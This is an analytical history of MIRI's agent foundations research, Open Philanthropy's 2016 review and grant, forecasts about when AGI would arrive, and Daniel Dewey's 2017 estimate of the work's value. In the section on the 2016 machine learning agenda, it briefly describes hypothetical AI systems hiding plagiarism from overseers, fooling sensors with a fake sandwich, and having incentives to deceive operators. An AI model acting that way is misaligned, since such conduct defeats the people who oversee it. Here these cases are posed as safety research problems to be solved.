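Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It was more tentative about the second conclusion because some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if somebody pursued them effectively. Both kinds of reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

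Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how much the reviewed work amounted to overall. It summarized their answer by comparing the work to what an intelligent but "unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more.

That comparison is harsh, but the sample left out MIRI's older work and was tilted towards recent recruits. Soares (2016) had expected another MIRI result, a solution to the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, to impress reviewers more than either Kosoy's draft or the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. It was not among the five, possibly because Christiano had co-written one of the papers behind it.

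### The twenty-year condition

The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to reach. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasoning for this, and at least two arguments could lead to it. One is that the theory would not be ready in time. The other is that systems produced by deep learning would not reason in the way MIRI's theory describes, so the theory would not apply to them. The difference matters to anyone asking whether MIRI needed decades. If the problem was time, more money and more researchers might have solved it, but if the theory did not apply, even a version finished by 2016 could have been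 of little use.

The published reviews are mostly about whether MIRI's research fit the kind of AI likely to be built. None of the advisers objected in them that MIRI would run out of time. One adviser wrote that the Fallenstein and Kumar paper might matter if AI turned out very different from what the field was then heading towards. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it could become relevant if people built systems radically different from those that would naturally follow from deep learning, if computing power became almost unlimited, or if AI improved so quickly that any forethought was precious. The last condition is about how fast AI improves once it gets going, and it could be met in 2020 or in 2080.

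On this reading, the 20 years in the condition are mainly a proxy for how closely transformative AI will resemble existing systems. The sooner it arrives, the more it will probably resemble them. A long wait helps MIRI's theory because it gives the field time to change direction, as well as giving MIRI time to finish.

The condition also had no probability attached. Karnofsky had based his own estimate, of at least a 10% chance, partly on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, three of the four people who supplied the condition. Those three and three other researchers had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI, and their combined views pointed to the same figure.

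Suppose the theory is worthless in the case the advisers described and has value *V* in every other case. If the bad case has probability *p*, the theory's expected value is (1 − *p*)*V*. At Karnofsky's minimum of 10%, the bad case reduces the expected value by only a tenth, and *p* would have to reach 50% to halve it. The advisers' own figures may have been higher than 10%, but unless they were much higher, the bad case cannot explain their low opinion of the agenda. They must also have doubted that it would be much use in the slower cases, and their reviews suggest that they did.

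It is also unclear what counts as deep learning. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for transformative AI. A system built that way might or might not fit the advisers' description. This matters because MIRI hoped its theory would influence how people built later systems, and one of those breakthroughs would have been its chance to do so.

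Nor did the advisers say that the theory would be useful if transformative AI took 40 years.

### Setting the sum

MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. He would put any further money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million.

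To let MIRI grow as fast as possible, Open Philanthropy would have given about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which could have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations. It had difficulty choosing a figure and thought it could make a case for anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000 as the sum that would most accurately signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but had not earned full funding. This was about what it expected to give strong, but not the strongest, academic researchers in the field. It considered MIRI's research alone less valuable than theirs, but thought MIRI's other contributions made up some of the difference.

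Open Philanthropy still made a grant, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, the money would also matter a great deal, because ordinary funders were unlikely to provide it.

Open Philanthropy also wanted more people to work on the risks of advanced AI, and it wanted them to disagree with each other. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about accidents and how hard they would be to prevent. Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some researchers to concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong, and thought MIRI might be especially good at this. It did not think MIRI was drawing many people away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI companies.

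Part of the grant rewarded past work. Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when few others paid it much attention. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality, and Open Philanthropy expected further benefits of a kind it could not predict. It called another part of the money a "participation grant", because MIRI's senior staff had put several times as much effort into the review as charities usually do when GiveWell pays them to take part. That effort alone would not have justified the full amount.

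MIRI was also ready to spend the money. Its research might improve, especially since some of its staff had begun a second agenda on machine learning. Open Philanthropy was hopeful about this agenda but also had doubts, because the work would compete more directly with mainstream research and only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on machine learning experience.

None of these reasons depended on transformative AI being far off. Open Philanthropy's hope that MIRI would do more machine learning research even fits short timelines better than long ones, because work on existing methods would still be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI first.

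Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for one year, with a strong chance of a second, and did not commit itself to waiting for a theory that might take decades. After two years it would probably review the work in more depth, and would want to see a stronger and clearer case for agent foundations, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. It thought it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years if it saw no stronger case for the research.

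Open Philanthropy weighed all this against the harm MIRI might do. It thought that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with it. Its main reservation was still about the research, whose value it doubted even after "a great deal of effort" to understand the case for it.

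### What MIRI predicted and how it replied

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them and to say which results would be meaningful. He also invited MIRI to tell him if the exercise was a waste of time and to suggest a better one. Soares sent back probabilities but warned that he hadn't thought too hard about them. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with the actual results.

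| Paper | Soares's forecast: bad / middling / good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% / 65% / 10% | One outside review, very favourable |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two outside reviews, both lukewarm or critical |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two outside reviews, both critical |

He did well on the two Garrabrant papers and badly on the one by Fallenstein and Kumar, whose success he had thought unlikely. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anybody called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. One reviewer could not confirm that it was right, though they did not quite call it incorrect. Soares later accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

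MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, probably whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, poor reviews are weak evidence against progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when MIRI had made real progress and 95% of the time when it hadn't, a poor review would lower a 50% estimate of the chance of progress only to about 46%. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the warning but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having.

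The warning is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the mathematics was easy. In comments that MIRI sent in advance, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that hard-looking mathematics was if anything a bad sign, a place where MIRI was still "flailing around". He expected the ideas eventually used in safe AI systems to be so simple that a reviewer would think they could have had them too. But the warning does little to address the advisers' doubts about whether the theory would apply to real systems, since those doubts did not depend on how difficult the theorems were. It also left outsiders with no obvious way to discover that MIRI was on the wrong track. Soares hoped this would get easier as MIRI built up a record of solving its chosen problems or failing to.

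Yudkowsky's comments are also some of the best evidence of how long MIRI thought its work would take to pay off. He described progress on the off-switch problem in stages. First, somebody sees that making a machine indifferent to its off switch is an open problem. Then somebody solves it for a machine with unlimited computing power. "Much later", somebody finds a version that works with the machine learning methods in use by then. He warned that real gains in safety from usable solutions might take a long time. That supports the claim that the research depended on having plenty of time, at least for its last stage. But he thought most of the benefit so far came from the first stage, when a simple statement of the problem stops future graduate students from making the obvious mistake, which could help even if AI came soon.

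Soares agreed with much of what the reviewers wrote. He thought the most severe review of *Asymptotic Convergence* was "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He disputed some technical points. When one reviewer asked why the paper ignored a simpler standard algorithm, he replied that the paper had constructed a case to show that this algorithm fails. In response to the complaint that the program in *Inductive Coherence* was extremely slow, he said that the best existing theories of ideal prediction describe procedures no computer can carry out, so a program that runs in doubly exponential time is progress.

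Soares agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for making claims about what a program will do, and he wanted a general theory of reasoning with limited computing power. He guessed that he really disagreed with the advisers because he was more pessimistic about aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and because he thought it was easier to change, through basic research, what kind of transformative AI would come first.

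The second of these directly answers the twenty-year condition. The advisers were asking whether the theory would be useful if deep learning prevailed, and Soares hoped it could help a different approach prevail. He compared the shift he had in mind to the shift from expert systems, which followed rules written by people, to deep learning. That took about 30 years, from the boom in expert systems in the early 1980s to the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Soares didn't say how long his own shift would take. If it took nearly as long, his plan needed more time than the condition allowed, and a faster shift would have needed many more people than MIRI employed.

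MIRI announced the grant, its largest to date, on 6 September. It called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the two Garrabrant papers had been steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction. Open Philanthropy had left that question open until somebody wrote up the logical induction result. Open Philanthropy (2017) later announced a renewal of $3.75 million over three years.

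### What other donors were to make of it

At the end of 2016, Open Philanthropy published its staff's suggestions for individual donors. Dewey and Beckstead, who had investigated MIRI most closely and had declined to fund it fully a few months earlier, both suggested giving to it. Dewey, who published his own estimate of the research's value the following year, called the size of the grant "fairly arbitrary" and advised people not to treat it as decisive evidence. His first reason for supporting MIRI was that it was ready to use more money, which very few organisations in the field were. His second was its value as a source of dissent, and his third was the possibility that its research was better than it seemed. MIRI was Beckstead's first choice among organisations working on the risks of AI, because he saw a larger funding gap there than at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he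 had once worked. He said that he tended to favour larger grants to such organisations than his colleagues did.

One donor who had taken no part in the review gave to MIRI for the first time late that year, while agreeing with much of the criticism. The donor was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, would solve AI safety, and wanted the field to pursue several. They thought the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was quite unfair. They were familiar with doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented. They also thought that stating a problem precisely for the first time was a large part of the achievement, even if the solution then turned out to be easy. In their view, supervision also helps less where there is no established field to learn from.

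Unlike Open Philanthropy, this donor considered long timelines when making the decision. They expected demand for safety work on existing systems to grow as AI improved over the coming decades, so that companies and other funders would take care of near-term problems. Donations would then achieve more in scenarios where advanced AI took longer. They saw important reasons to focus on the possibility that AI would arrive particularly soon, but thought researchers could do more about it by choosing what to work on than donors could by choosing whom to fund. A donor could accept that argument and still think AI would probably arrive early, as long as the later scenarios were likely enough to matter and work on them lacked funding.

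## MIRI's machine learning agenda of 2016 and its revised forecast of 2017

When Open Philanthropy published its review in September 2016, about half of MIRI's research team had already chosen to work on the possibility that AI would arrive early. MIRI (2016) had announced a second research agenda that May. Jessica Taylor led it, and she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. Taylor described MIRI's general agenda as agnostic about when machines would match people at reasoning and whether they would resemble existing machine learning systems. For the new project, she asked what would follow if methods similar to existing ones produced AGI.

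Christiano had suggested many of the agenda's initial ideas, and Taylor thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussing them. So all four advisers behind the twenty-year condition had also helped MIRI plan for a case very close to the one the condition described.

In October, when MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Taylor said that she and her colleagues had asked what research they would do if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would be much like deep learning. This was a planning assumption. In a talk that year, which MIRI wrote up in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), she called it only "plausible" that AGI would have much in common with present-day machine learning. She did share Open Philanthropy's view that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. She also thought the early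 case was worth preparing for even if it was unlikely, because people will have done less safety research by then and each extra piece of work will count for more.

When the full agenda came out in July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described it as more helpful if advanced AI was "relatively near", and again called agent foundations more agnostic about dates. Calling agent foundations agnostic is a little generous, because MIRI would have had less need of a separate agenda for the near case if the older one had been just as useful whenever AGI came. MIRI's stated principle for the older agenda was to start with the least understood problems, because they would probably need the most work and were most likely to change how people saw the rest. Following that principle doesn't require a view on timelines, but it selects problems that take a long time to solve.

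### The eight problems

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, which ruled out methods that relied on the system failing to discover a fact or think of a trick.

One problem was getting a system to detect when its training data leave a question open. Taylor and colleagues retold a parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The network does suspiciously well, and the researchers find that all the Soviet pictures were taken on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. It has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would keep every rule that fits the training data, in this case one about tanks and one about brightness, and answer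 only when the rules agree. Given a picture of an American tank in sunshine, the two rules would disagree, and the system would ask a person. Methods of this kind already existed, but the efficient ones handled only simple sets of rules, and their guarantees held only if the set contained a correct rule.

The 2016 agenda also covered the problem of oversight. People can train a system by rating what it does, but some bad work is easier to do than to detect. A program that writes novels might plagiarise one and disguise the copying well enough to get past a text search. Christiano had suggested training such a program to submit a report with each novel, such as a list of the works it had copied from. Taylor and colleagues wanted the report to be informative even when it lowered the novel's rating. Nobody knew what form a report should take if it had to expose kinds of cheating that the designers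 had not thought of.

Taylor and colleagues also wanted to give systems goals about the world instead of about their own sensors. Suppose a system is meant to put food in a room, and its makers train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. A fake sandwich that weighs the right amount and looks real would satisfy all three. More sensors would make the fake harder to produce, but a capable enough system might still produce one. The researchers wanted a system that would give the fake a low score even if it knew how to make one.

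The other five problems were imitating people at difficult tasks, learning a concept without straying to very unusual examples of it, limiting side effects, stopping once a goal is mostly achieved, and removing any incentive to deceive operators or compete with them for resources. All of this was closer to mainstream machine learning than MIRI's work in logic, but most of it was still theoretical. The advisers' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* addressed some of the same problems through experiments on existing systems.

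### What became of it

MIRI made little progress on the agenda. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) scored the institute's public research from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable) and classed most of the machine learning work under error tolerance and value specification. For 2016, MIRI had predicted a 3 in each, but it gave itself a 1 in error tolerance and a 2 in value specification. Logical uncertainty and related work, which belonged to agent foundations, got a 5. Soares predicted a 1 in both machine learning categories for 2017.

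MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, that research priorities had shifted, and that four new researchers had joined. According to *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI still considered the agenda's problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, against an estimate of $2.25 million, and the biggest reason for the difference was that the agenda's researchers had left.

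Taylor and her colleagues had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable. MIRI's researchers had a much stronger hunch that a solution existed for logical uncertainty, and a clearer idea of what a good one would look like, than they did for goals about the world, a problem it wasn't clear anyone could even state mathematically. Taylor officially led the agenda but spent much of the time on other work, including logical induction. By December 2017, MIRI had grouped most of the agenda under "robust delegation", one of four new headings for agent foundations (MIRI, 2017).

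In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside reviewer who had thought MIRI's turn to machine learning was a mistake found that the change was smaller than expected, because most of MIRI's output was still on agent foundations.

MIRI had a plan in case AGI arrived within 20 years, but dropped most of it after little more than a year, even though its staff were coming to expect AGI sooner.

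### The forecast of April 2017

*2017 Updates and Strategy* is the most direct evidence of what MIRI's staff believed about time. Senior staff had reassessed how far off AGI was and now thought shorter timelines more likely than before. MIRI gave four kinds of evidence, and said the list was far from complete:

- AI research was visibly more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably go into it.
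- AGI was attracting more attention from scholars, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made it their stated goal.
- Research groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer signs of being profitable.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best within a few months.

AlphaGo impressed MIRI's staff because existing techniques had met so few obstacles on a task that people find very hard, though MIRI did not regard it as a great conceptual advance. The staff lowered their estimate of how many new ideas researchers would need before machines could rival people at other tasks.

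The staff disagreed about the timeline. Collectively, they assigned "medium-to-high probability" to scenarios in which nobody had developed AGI by, for example, 2035. On average, they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

Together, these two statements imply that if the staff still thought in 2017 that 18 more years without AGI was quite possible or even likely, they thought it even more likely in 2015 and 2016, when donors were paying for the team to grow and Open Philanthropy was reviewing its work. This is better support for the claim that MIRI expected to have decades than anything its leaders had published by 2015. However, the forecast is an average of differing opinions and gives no figure, and "medium" might mean no more than an even chance.

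MIRI concluded that if AGI came sooner, fewer new organisations would have time to become important, so its relations with existing ones mattered more. It spent less effort on broad outreach and more on exchanging views with OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. It also concluded that shorter timelines changed which lines of research could produce results in time, and made AGI more likely to resemble existing machine learning. MIRI therefore began hiring software engineers to test ideas, and started exploratory research that it kept private. It had already begun both changes, and now sped them up.

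MIRI also planned to explain why aligning AGI might require a major "multi-year" effort in the near future, and why such an effort might come close to being enough. That is much shorter than the decades usually attributed to its programme, though it concerned alignment as a whole and not the completion of agent foundations.

### 2035 and 2036

The 20 years in the advisers' judgement ran to 2036, a year after the date MIRI used, so the two are easy to compare. MIRI itself assigned a good deal of probability to AGI arriving too late for the advisers' objection to apply.

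How much the objection covers can only be guessed. If the staff put a 60% probability on no AGI by 2035, and thought that AGI arriving sooner had a 75% chance of coming through deep learning, the objection would cover 0.4 × 0.75, or 30% of the possibilities. But the advisers were talking about transformative AI, which could come before AGI, and MIRI itself thought AGI was most likely to resemble existing systems if it came early. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 90% chance of coming through deep learning if it does, the objection covers 45%.

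On either set of invented figures, MIRI could fully accept the advisers' judgement and still think its theory would more likely than not avoid the case they were worried about, but it could not treat that case as remote. In the October 2016 question session, MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote that he would probably do something different if MIRI's research was going too slowly, academia and industry looked too hard to steer, and his estimate of the time until "game-changing AI" was small enough.

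### Starting without a forecast

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for better forecasts. The title of his essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), refers to experiments that Bibb Latané and John Darley began in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room, and five of eight groups of three did not report it. In later variations, a student alone reacted 75% of the time, and a student with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but makes it socially acceptable to leave. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would make it similarly acceptable to act on concerns about AGI.

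Yudkowsky did not think that experts would see artificial general intelligence coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that most people know less than Wright and Fermi did, and that they judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with current tools, which improve quickly. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years before.

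He also doubted that confident forecasts of distant AGI were based on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Yudkowsky's evidence from surveys is weaker. AI researchers asked when machines would take over all occupations gave a median of 121 years, while those asked when machines would do every task better than people gave a median of 44. Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to what was respectable to say. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* pointed out that the first group had just estimated when machines would take over a series of individual occupations, and probably felt obliged to give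 a later date for all occupations than for any of those.

None of this requires AGI to be close. One commenter thought it was probably further away than Yudkowsky did but, after going through his points one by one, did not dispute that there would be no alarm. Yudkowsky's example was Stuart Russell's remark that if we knew aliens would land in 30 years, we would start preparing now. He had seen people delay in MIRI's early days, when those who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later.

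If he was right, MIRI didn't need to expect decades before AGI, or any other timeline, to justify starting work. But he listed agent foundations, the machine learning agenda and *Concrete Problems* together as research that people could do at once, and his argument supports all three equally.

Another commenter gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, however many have already been made. Suppose AGI likewise has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The expected wait is then 20 years for as long as it hasn't arrived, and a theory that takes 20 years to develop has a chance of 0.95²⁰, about 36%, of being ready in time. If researchers first wait ten years for a clearer sign, the chance falls to 0.95³⁰, about 21%, and they learn nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky's case for starting now is sound, and it also holds, less strongly, if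 the yearly chance is 1%.

The choice of project is more sensitive to the yearly chance that AGI arrives. A practical project that takes five years would have a 77% chance of being ready in time if the yearly chance is 5%, and a 95% chance if it is 1%. The theory's chance at the 1% rate is 82%. To be the better choice, the finished theory must be worth about 2.2 times as much as the practical project at the 5% rate, but only about 1.2 times as much at the 1% rate. MIRI's leaders could justify choosing the theory even at the 5% rate, because they thought aligning AGI would be much more difficult without a basic theory of reasoning. Donors who were less sure of that had more reason to care about when AGI would arrive.

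## Daniel Dewey's 2017 estimate of the work's value, and MIRI's reply

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, was among those who were less sure. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it hoped to write more about MIRI's research, and in July 2017 Dewey posted his own assessment of highly reliable agent design (HRAD) on the Effective Altruism Forum. *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017) gave his reasons for doubt, with rough probabilities. He warned that his colleagues, the technical advisers and MIRI's staff had disagreed with parts of a draft, and that some of it was very likely mistaken, though he did not know which parts.

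### The case as Dewey understood it

Dewey and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed cases for HRAD, but none seemed to capture MIRI's views very well. He fell back on a simple one, in wording that was his and Karnofsky's:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
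3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers who lack such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe, and the right way to build advanced AI starts with finding one.

The case does not rely on predicting any particular failure. Dewey saw it as an argument for basic science, like the work of Faraday, Einstein or Turing, which uncovered important truths that were hard to predict. No step contains a date, so the argument is as strong for AI in 2025 as for AI in 2080. But it covers only what designers need, and leaves open whether anyone can supply it in time.

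Dewey agreed with much of this. He found existing theories such as AIXI unsatisfying for most of the reasons MIRI did, and he thought people should be very worried about any advanced system they could not describe well enough to trust. But he doubted that HRAD would produce such a description.

### Why he doubted it

HRAD aims at what Dewey called a complete axiomatic description, a set of axioms that fully describes some part of reasoning and that researchers choose because the axioms are desirable in themselves. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. For AIXI, he could report only that two very accomplished machine learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. He also thought that HRAD's results might be too demanding to apply, or might lose their attractive properties once engineers approximated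 them. Even the concepts might be wrong for the purpose. For example, a neural network that learns to predict its inputs can in theory be described as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but that may not help anybody understand how the network works or might fail.

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at 25%, with a question mark. He thought it less likely "if advanced AI is reached soon", because the systems would then be more likely to resemble existing machine learning. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different, and he didn't know how to gather much evidence about that. His explanation supports reading the advisers' 20-year figure mainly as a proxy for how closely advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning.

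He also thought that more AI researchers would have backed HRAD if it were very promising. He accepted that MIRI's distance from academia and its unusual way of writing explained some of the lack of interest. He had seen something similar in philosophy, where few people had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance. But the outside reviewers of 2016 didn't seem prejudiced, since they had mostly described MIRI's papers accurately and some had been impressed by one of them. AI researchers, including students at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, were also working on MIRI's other topics, such as corrigibility. His biggest single piece of evidence was probably the opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

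Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who had long written about decision theory on LessWrong, objected in the comments that all four advisers had machine learning backgrounds or favoured approaches that used it. Steinhardt, one of the four, replied that he was quite critical of deep learning, and that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before changing direction. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the advisers did not understand MIRI, but it does less to rule out a shared blind spot, a worry Steinhardt had some sympathy with.

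Finally, Dewey doubted MIRI's view that other research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on HRAD. He preferred an approach he called learning to reason from humans, for which he drew heavily on Christiano. In machine learning, a system usually works out its own way of making decisions as it pursues a high score. Dewey wanted researchers to train the reasoning itself, using human demonstrations and approval, so that a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to notice unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and check with people.

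Such a system would not have to understand people perfectly. Christiano had argued that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to see that they would not approve of a machine killing its user. A system that roughly understands what people approve of will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, so they can then correct its remaining mistakes.

This approach fitted existing machine learning, so it would still be useful if advanced AI came soon. Dewey gave a 75% chance, again with a question mark, that research of this kind was more promising than HRAD. He didn't go higher because few people had worked on it, and because a system far beyond human ability might be much harder to align if it had learned its rules of reasoning. He also acknowledged that parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliability.

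### What the 10% measured

Dewey ended up with four probabilities, which are easy to confuse.

| Dewey's figure | What he thought had that probability |
|---|---|
| About 25% | HRAD produces descriptions that people can usefully apply to advanced AI |
| About 20% | Mature HRAD significantly helps people build aligned AI, if they do relatively little other alignment research |
| About 75% | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD |
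| About 10% | Mature HRAD significantly helps, once the other research is taken into account |

Dewey treated the 10% as the figure that mattered for decisions. The fall from 20% to 10% implies that he expected other research to make a mature theory unnecessary in about half the cases where it would have helped. If other research had a 75% chance of being enough whether or not HRAD worked, the 20% would fall to 5%. His 10% makes sense if HRAD is most useful where the alternatives run into trouble, and he wrote that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD.

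Both the 20% and the 10% are conditional on HRAD reaching "a high level of maturity", so they don't account for the chance that it never gets there or gets there too late. Someone who gave MIRI a one-in-three chance of finishing in time would have to cut the 10% to about 3%, unless an unfinished theory would also be useful.

A 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is still high, and Dewey was excited to support at least some of the work. As in 2016, others were likely to neglect HRAD and MIRI was ready to use more money, both of which favoured funding it. But he expected most of the value of current grants to come from bringing people into the field, and HRAD attracted few AI researchers. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Three months later, Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI a much larger grant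 than in 2016.

Dewey wanted to keep enough HRAD research going that people would find out if it was more important than it looked. Finding out would take some time, but not decades. The plan assumes there would still be time to act on that discovery.

Some readers found the conclusion odd. One commenter thought that if a subject had a 10% chance of being instrumental in humanity's survival, everyone available should work on it. On LessWrong, *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted an argument that research should be spread over different assumptions, and that MIRI was useful because no other group shared its assumptions. That argument supports funding MIRI but doesn't establish how much funding it should get.

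In *What just happened?*, a history of the field, former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Ngo (2026) accused Dewey of deferring to the taste of people who didn't yet take the risks of AGI seriously. This is unfair as a criticism of the estimate, because the advisers Dewey relied on most did take those risks seriously. It is a better criticism of the funding decision, but if a grant is meant to attract AI researchers, what they find attractive matters even if they are wrong.

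### How much a date could change the estimate

Dewey did not say when he expected advanced AI. One commenter asked whether there was a focus on timelines shorter than 20 years, and nobody replied.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the date could matter, using Dewey's 10% and some invented figures. Let *q* be the chance that advanced AI arrives within 20 years through deep learning. Suppose a mature theory has a 2% chance of significantly helping in that case, and a chance *u* otherwise. Its overall chance of helping is then 0.02*q* + *u*(1 − *q*).

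If *q* is 30% and the overall figure is 10%, *u* is (0.10 − 0.006) / 0.70, or about 13%. For a donor who agrees with all of this but puts *q* at 80%, the overall figure falls to 0.016 + 0.027, or about 4%. That donor values the theory less than half as much only because they expect AI sooner.

On these figures, HRAD's value depends heavily on AI taking longer or coming by another route, whether or not anyone expects either. Those cases account for about 94% of the theory's value at a *q* of 30%, and still more than 60% of the remaining value at 80%.

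That result depends largely on the 2%. If the theory has an 8% chance of helping in the early case, *u* is about 11%, and raising *q* from 30% to 80% lowers the overall figure only from 10% to about 8.6%. People who think the theory would apply almost as well to neural networks therefore have little reason to worry about when AI arrives, except that the research might not be finished in time. Dewey was not sure how much he and MIRI disagreed about how well the theory would apply. He suspected that the real disagreement might be about whether the alternatives could work.

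### Mistakes that are hard to repair late

Soares replied in the comments on Dewey's write-up that the four steps were a decent summary, but added that many mistakes that seem small early in the design make a system extremely difficult to align later. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. Decades later the choice was still a major source of security flaws, because software that loses track of where the text ends can overwrite other parts of the computer's memory.

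Dewey did not think the code for AGI had to be free of bugs or provably safe. If a design had a serious flaw, he expected the system would most likely just not work. If a careful team's project failed, he thought the likely reasons were that the team could not build AGI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but could not fix it "in any reasonable amount of time".

Soares worried about running out of time at the end of a project, because he expected ways of directing a system's reasoning to be particularly hard to build from scratch late in development. Dewey hoped that failures in earlier systems would show researchers whether they needed HRAD, though he accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems. If Soares was right, even an early warning might leave too little time to develop the theory. This strengthens MIRI's case for starting early,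 though MIRI may still have started too late.

Dewey asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that HRAD would address. Soares replied that he expected an understanding of how agents reason to help with many failures at once, including deception and unstable goals, but that there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure. This is reasonable for basic research, but it leaves no obvious point at which the theory is good enough to use, and so no easy way to estimate how long the work would take.

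They also disagreed about precedents. Soares thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He thought better examples of useful theory were the work of Bayes, whose essay on probability was published in 1763, and of Turing, Shannon and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. These examples are not much of a guide to how fast theory reaches practice. Dewey suggested a quicker test, which was to see whether a theory of logical uncertainty helped explain how systems like AlphaGo fail, because AlphaGo in effect estimates the results of calculations that are too long to carry out. He thought such attempts were the most likely way for his confidence in HRAD to rise.

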